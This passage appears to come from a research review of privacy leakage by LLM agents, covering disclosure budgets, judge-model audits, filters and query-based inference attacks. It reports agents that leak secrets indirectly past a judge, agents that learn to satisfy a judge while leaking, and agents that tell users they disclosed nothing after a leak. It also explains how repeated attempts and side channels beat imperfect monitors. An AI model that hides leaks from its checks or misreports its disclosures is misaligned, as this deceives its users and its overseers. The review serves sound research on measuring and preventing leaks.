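Raising the budget from 1.0 to 2.0 increased leakage but not the number of tasks completed. One of the five attackers could also see failures and budget outcomes, so the test covers some of what denials might reveal. But the protection the budget gives depends on how accurate the risk estimates are, and a cleverer attacker might infer more than those estimates allow for.

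### Asking a model whether an answer is safe

Many agents rely on a language model's opinion that a disclosure is safe, which is an approximate audit with an unknown error rate. In a study by He and colleagues, a judge model looked for disclosures in shopping sessions by an untrained agent. In the sessions that the judge considered clean, an observer could still tell the two versions of the user's story apart 61 to 65 percent of the time. The agent had replaced private facts with vaguer phrases, such as "a personal transition" for a spouse's gender transition.

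Training an agent to satisfy such a judge can hide the problem. When He et al. penalised only explicit mentions of private facts, the agent soon mentioned them only 2 percent of the time, but the observer was still right about them 66 to 94 percent of the time. The observer's accuracy fell to chance only when the agent stopped answering the shop's assistant.

Agents are also poor judges of their own conduct. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests, agents revealed the secret in 56.7 percent of the sessions in which they had noted in their memory that they must not share it. In 34.5 percent of all sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

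A judge can be more accurate if it knows the secret. In *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), a model reads the conversation and the true secret after each turn and decides whether the conversation has revealed it. This is a sensible way to measure leaks, but if the same model decided which answers to block, its refusals, like the denial about clinic A, could reveal the secret.

Even a good judge gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If it misses one dangerous answer in 20, and its errors are independent, an attacker with 20 attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. A fixed limit on total disclosure still restricts the damage when the judge is wrong.

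### How far the theorems apply

Some researchers argue that judging disclosures one at a time is unsound in principle. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) analyses chains of agents in which each agent respects its own privacy limit. It finds that small leaks can grow along the chain, and concludes that limits on individual agents can't guarantee privacy for the whole system.

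He and colleagues prove a related result about checks that read only part of what a recipient sees. Suppose a filter reads messages but not calendar entries, and two agents send the same messages. One always makes the calendar entry for Dodd's appointment blue. The other makes it blue for clinic A and green for any other clinic. The filter would rate both agents equally, although only the second reveals whether the clinic is A.

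These arguments leave room for some case-by-case decisions. The cautious agent in the clinic example can decide on each question as it arrives without ever breaking its rule because it has the full history, a complete list of possible answers and a correct idea of what the colleague knows. Agents that write free text seldom have all three.

The opposing view is that the theorems describe determined questioners who ask a great many questions, while most agents leak secrets by stating them. Dinur and Nissim's practical attack needs more questions than there are people in the database, and few people who write to an assistant would ask that many. Ogundoyin and Ikram found no confirmed case in which anyone could reconstruct a secret from messages that didn't contain it, and most of the direct disclosures came early.

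Another experiment tested a filter that checks each message and removes any protected value the recipient isn't entitled to. The filter cut the share of these values that got through from 96.7 percent to 29.25 percent. It kept 94.1 percent of permitted disclosures, whereas removing every sensitive value regardless of the recipient kept only 20.5 percent. In 95.5 percent of the remaining leaks, the filter had failed to detect the value, so better detection would help more than a record of past answers.

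The number of questions an attacker needs depends on the secret. Reconstructing a database of 10,000 people takes thousands of answers, but four well-chosen questions are enough to identify one clinic among 16, and 20 are enough for a secret with a million possible values. An ordinary conversation can easily include 20 questions.

An agent's replies can also reveal private information when the recipient is not an attacker. Huang and colleagues gave agents routine requests, such as arranging a hotel or a dinner, and had a second model guess the user's private attribute from the reply. The table shows how often at least one of five sample replies named the attribute, and how often at least one let the second model identify it within three guesses. The second figure excludes the share of correct guesses the model made when the agent knew nothing about the attribute.

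| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Identified, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Identified, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Most of Muse-Spark-1.3's leaks were direct when it had an ordinary prompt. But three models almost never named the attribute when their instructions stressed privacy, and nearly all their remaining leaks were indirect. A filter that looks only for stated secrets would miss the indirect ones.

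Huang and colleagues' results don't show that an agent needs a record of past answers, because all the clues were in a single reply. Checking what a reader could infer from the reply, instead of what it stated, might have caught many of them. For an agent that writes to a hotel once, improving that check would probably help more than keeping a disclosure budget. A company's data agent is much closer to the situation in the theorems, because the same staff can question it every day and subtract one exact total from another.
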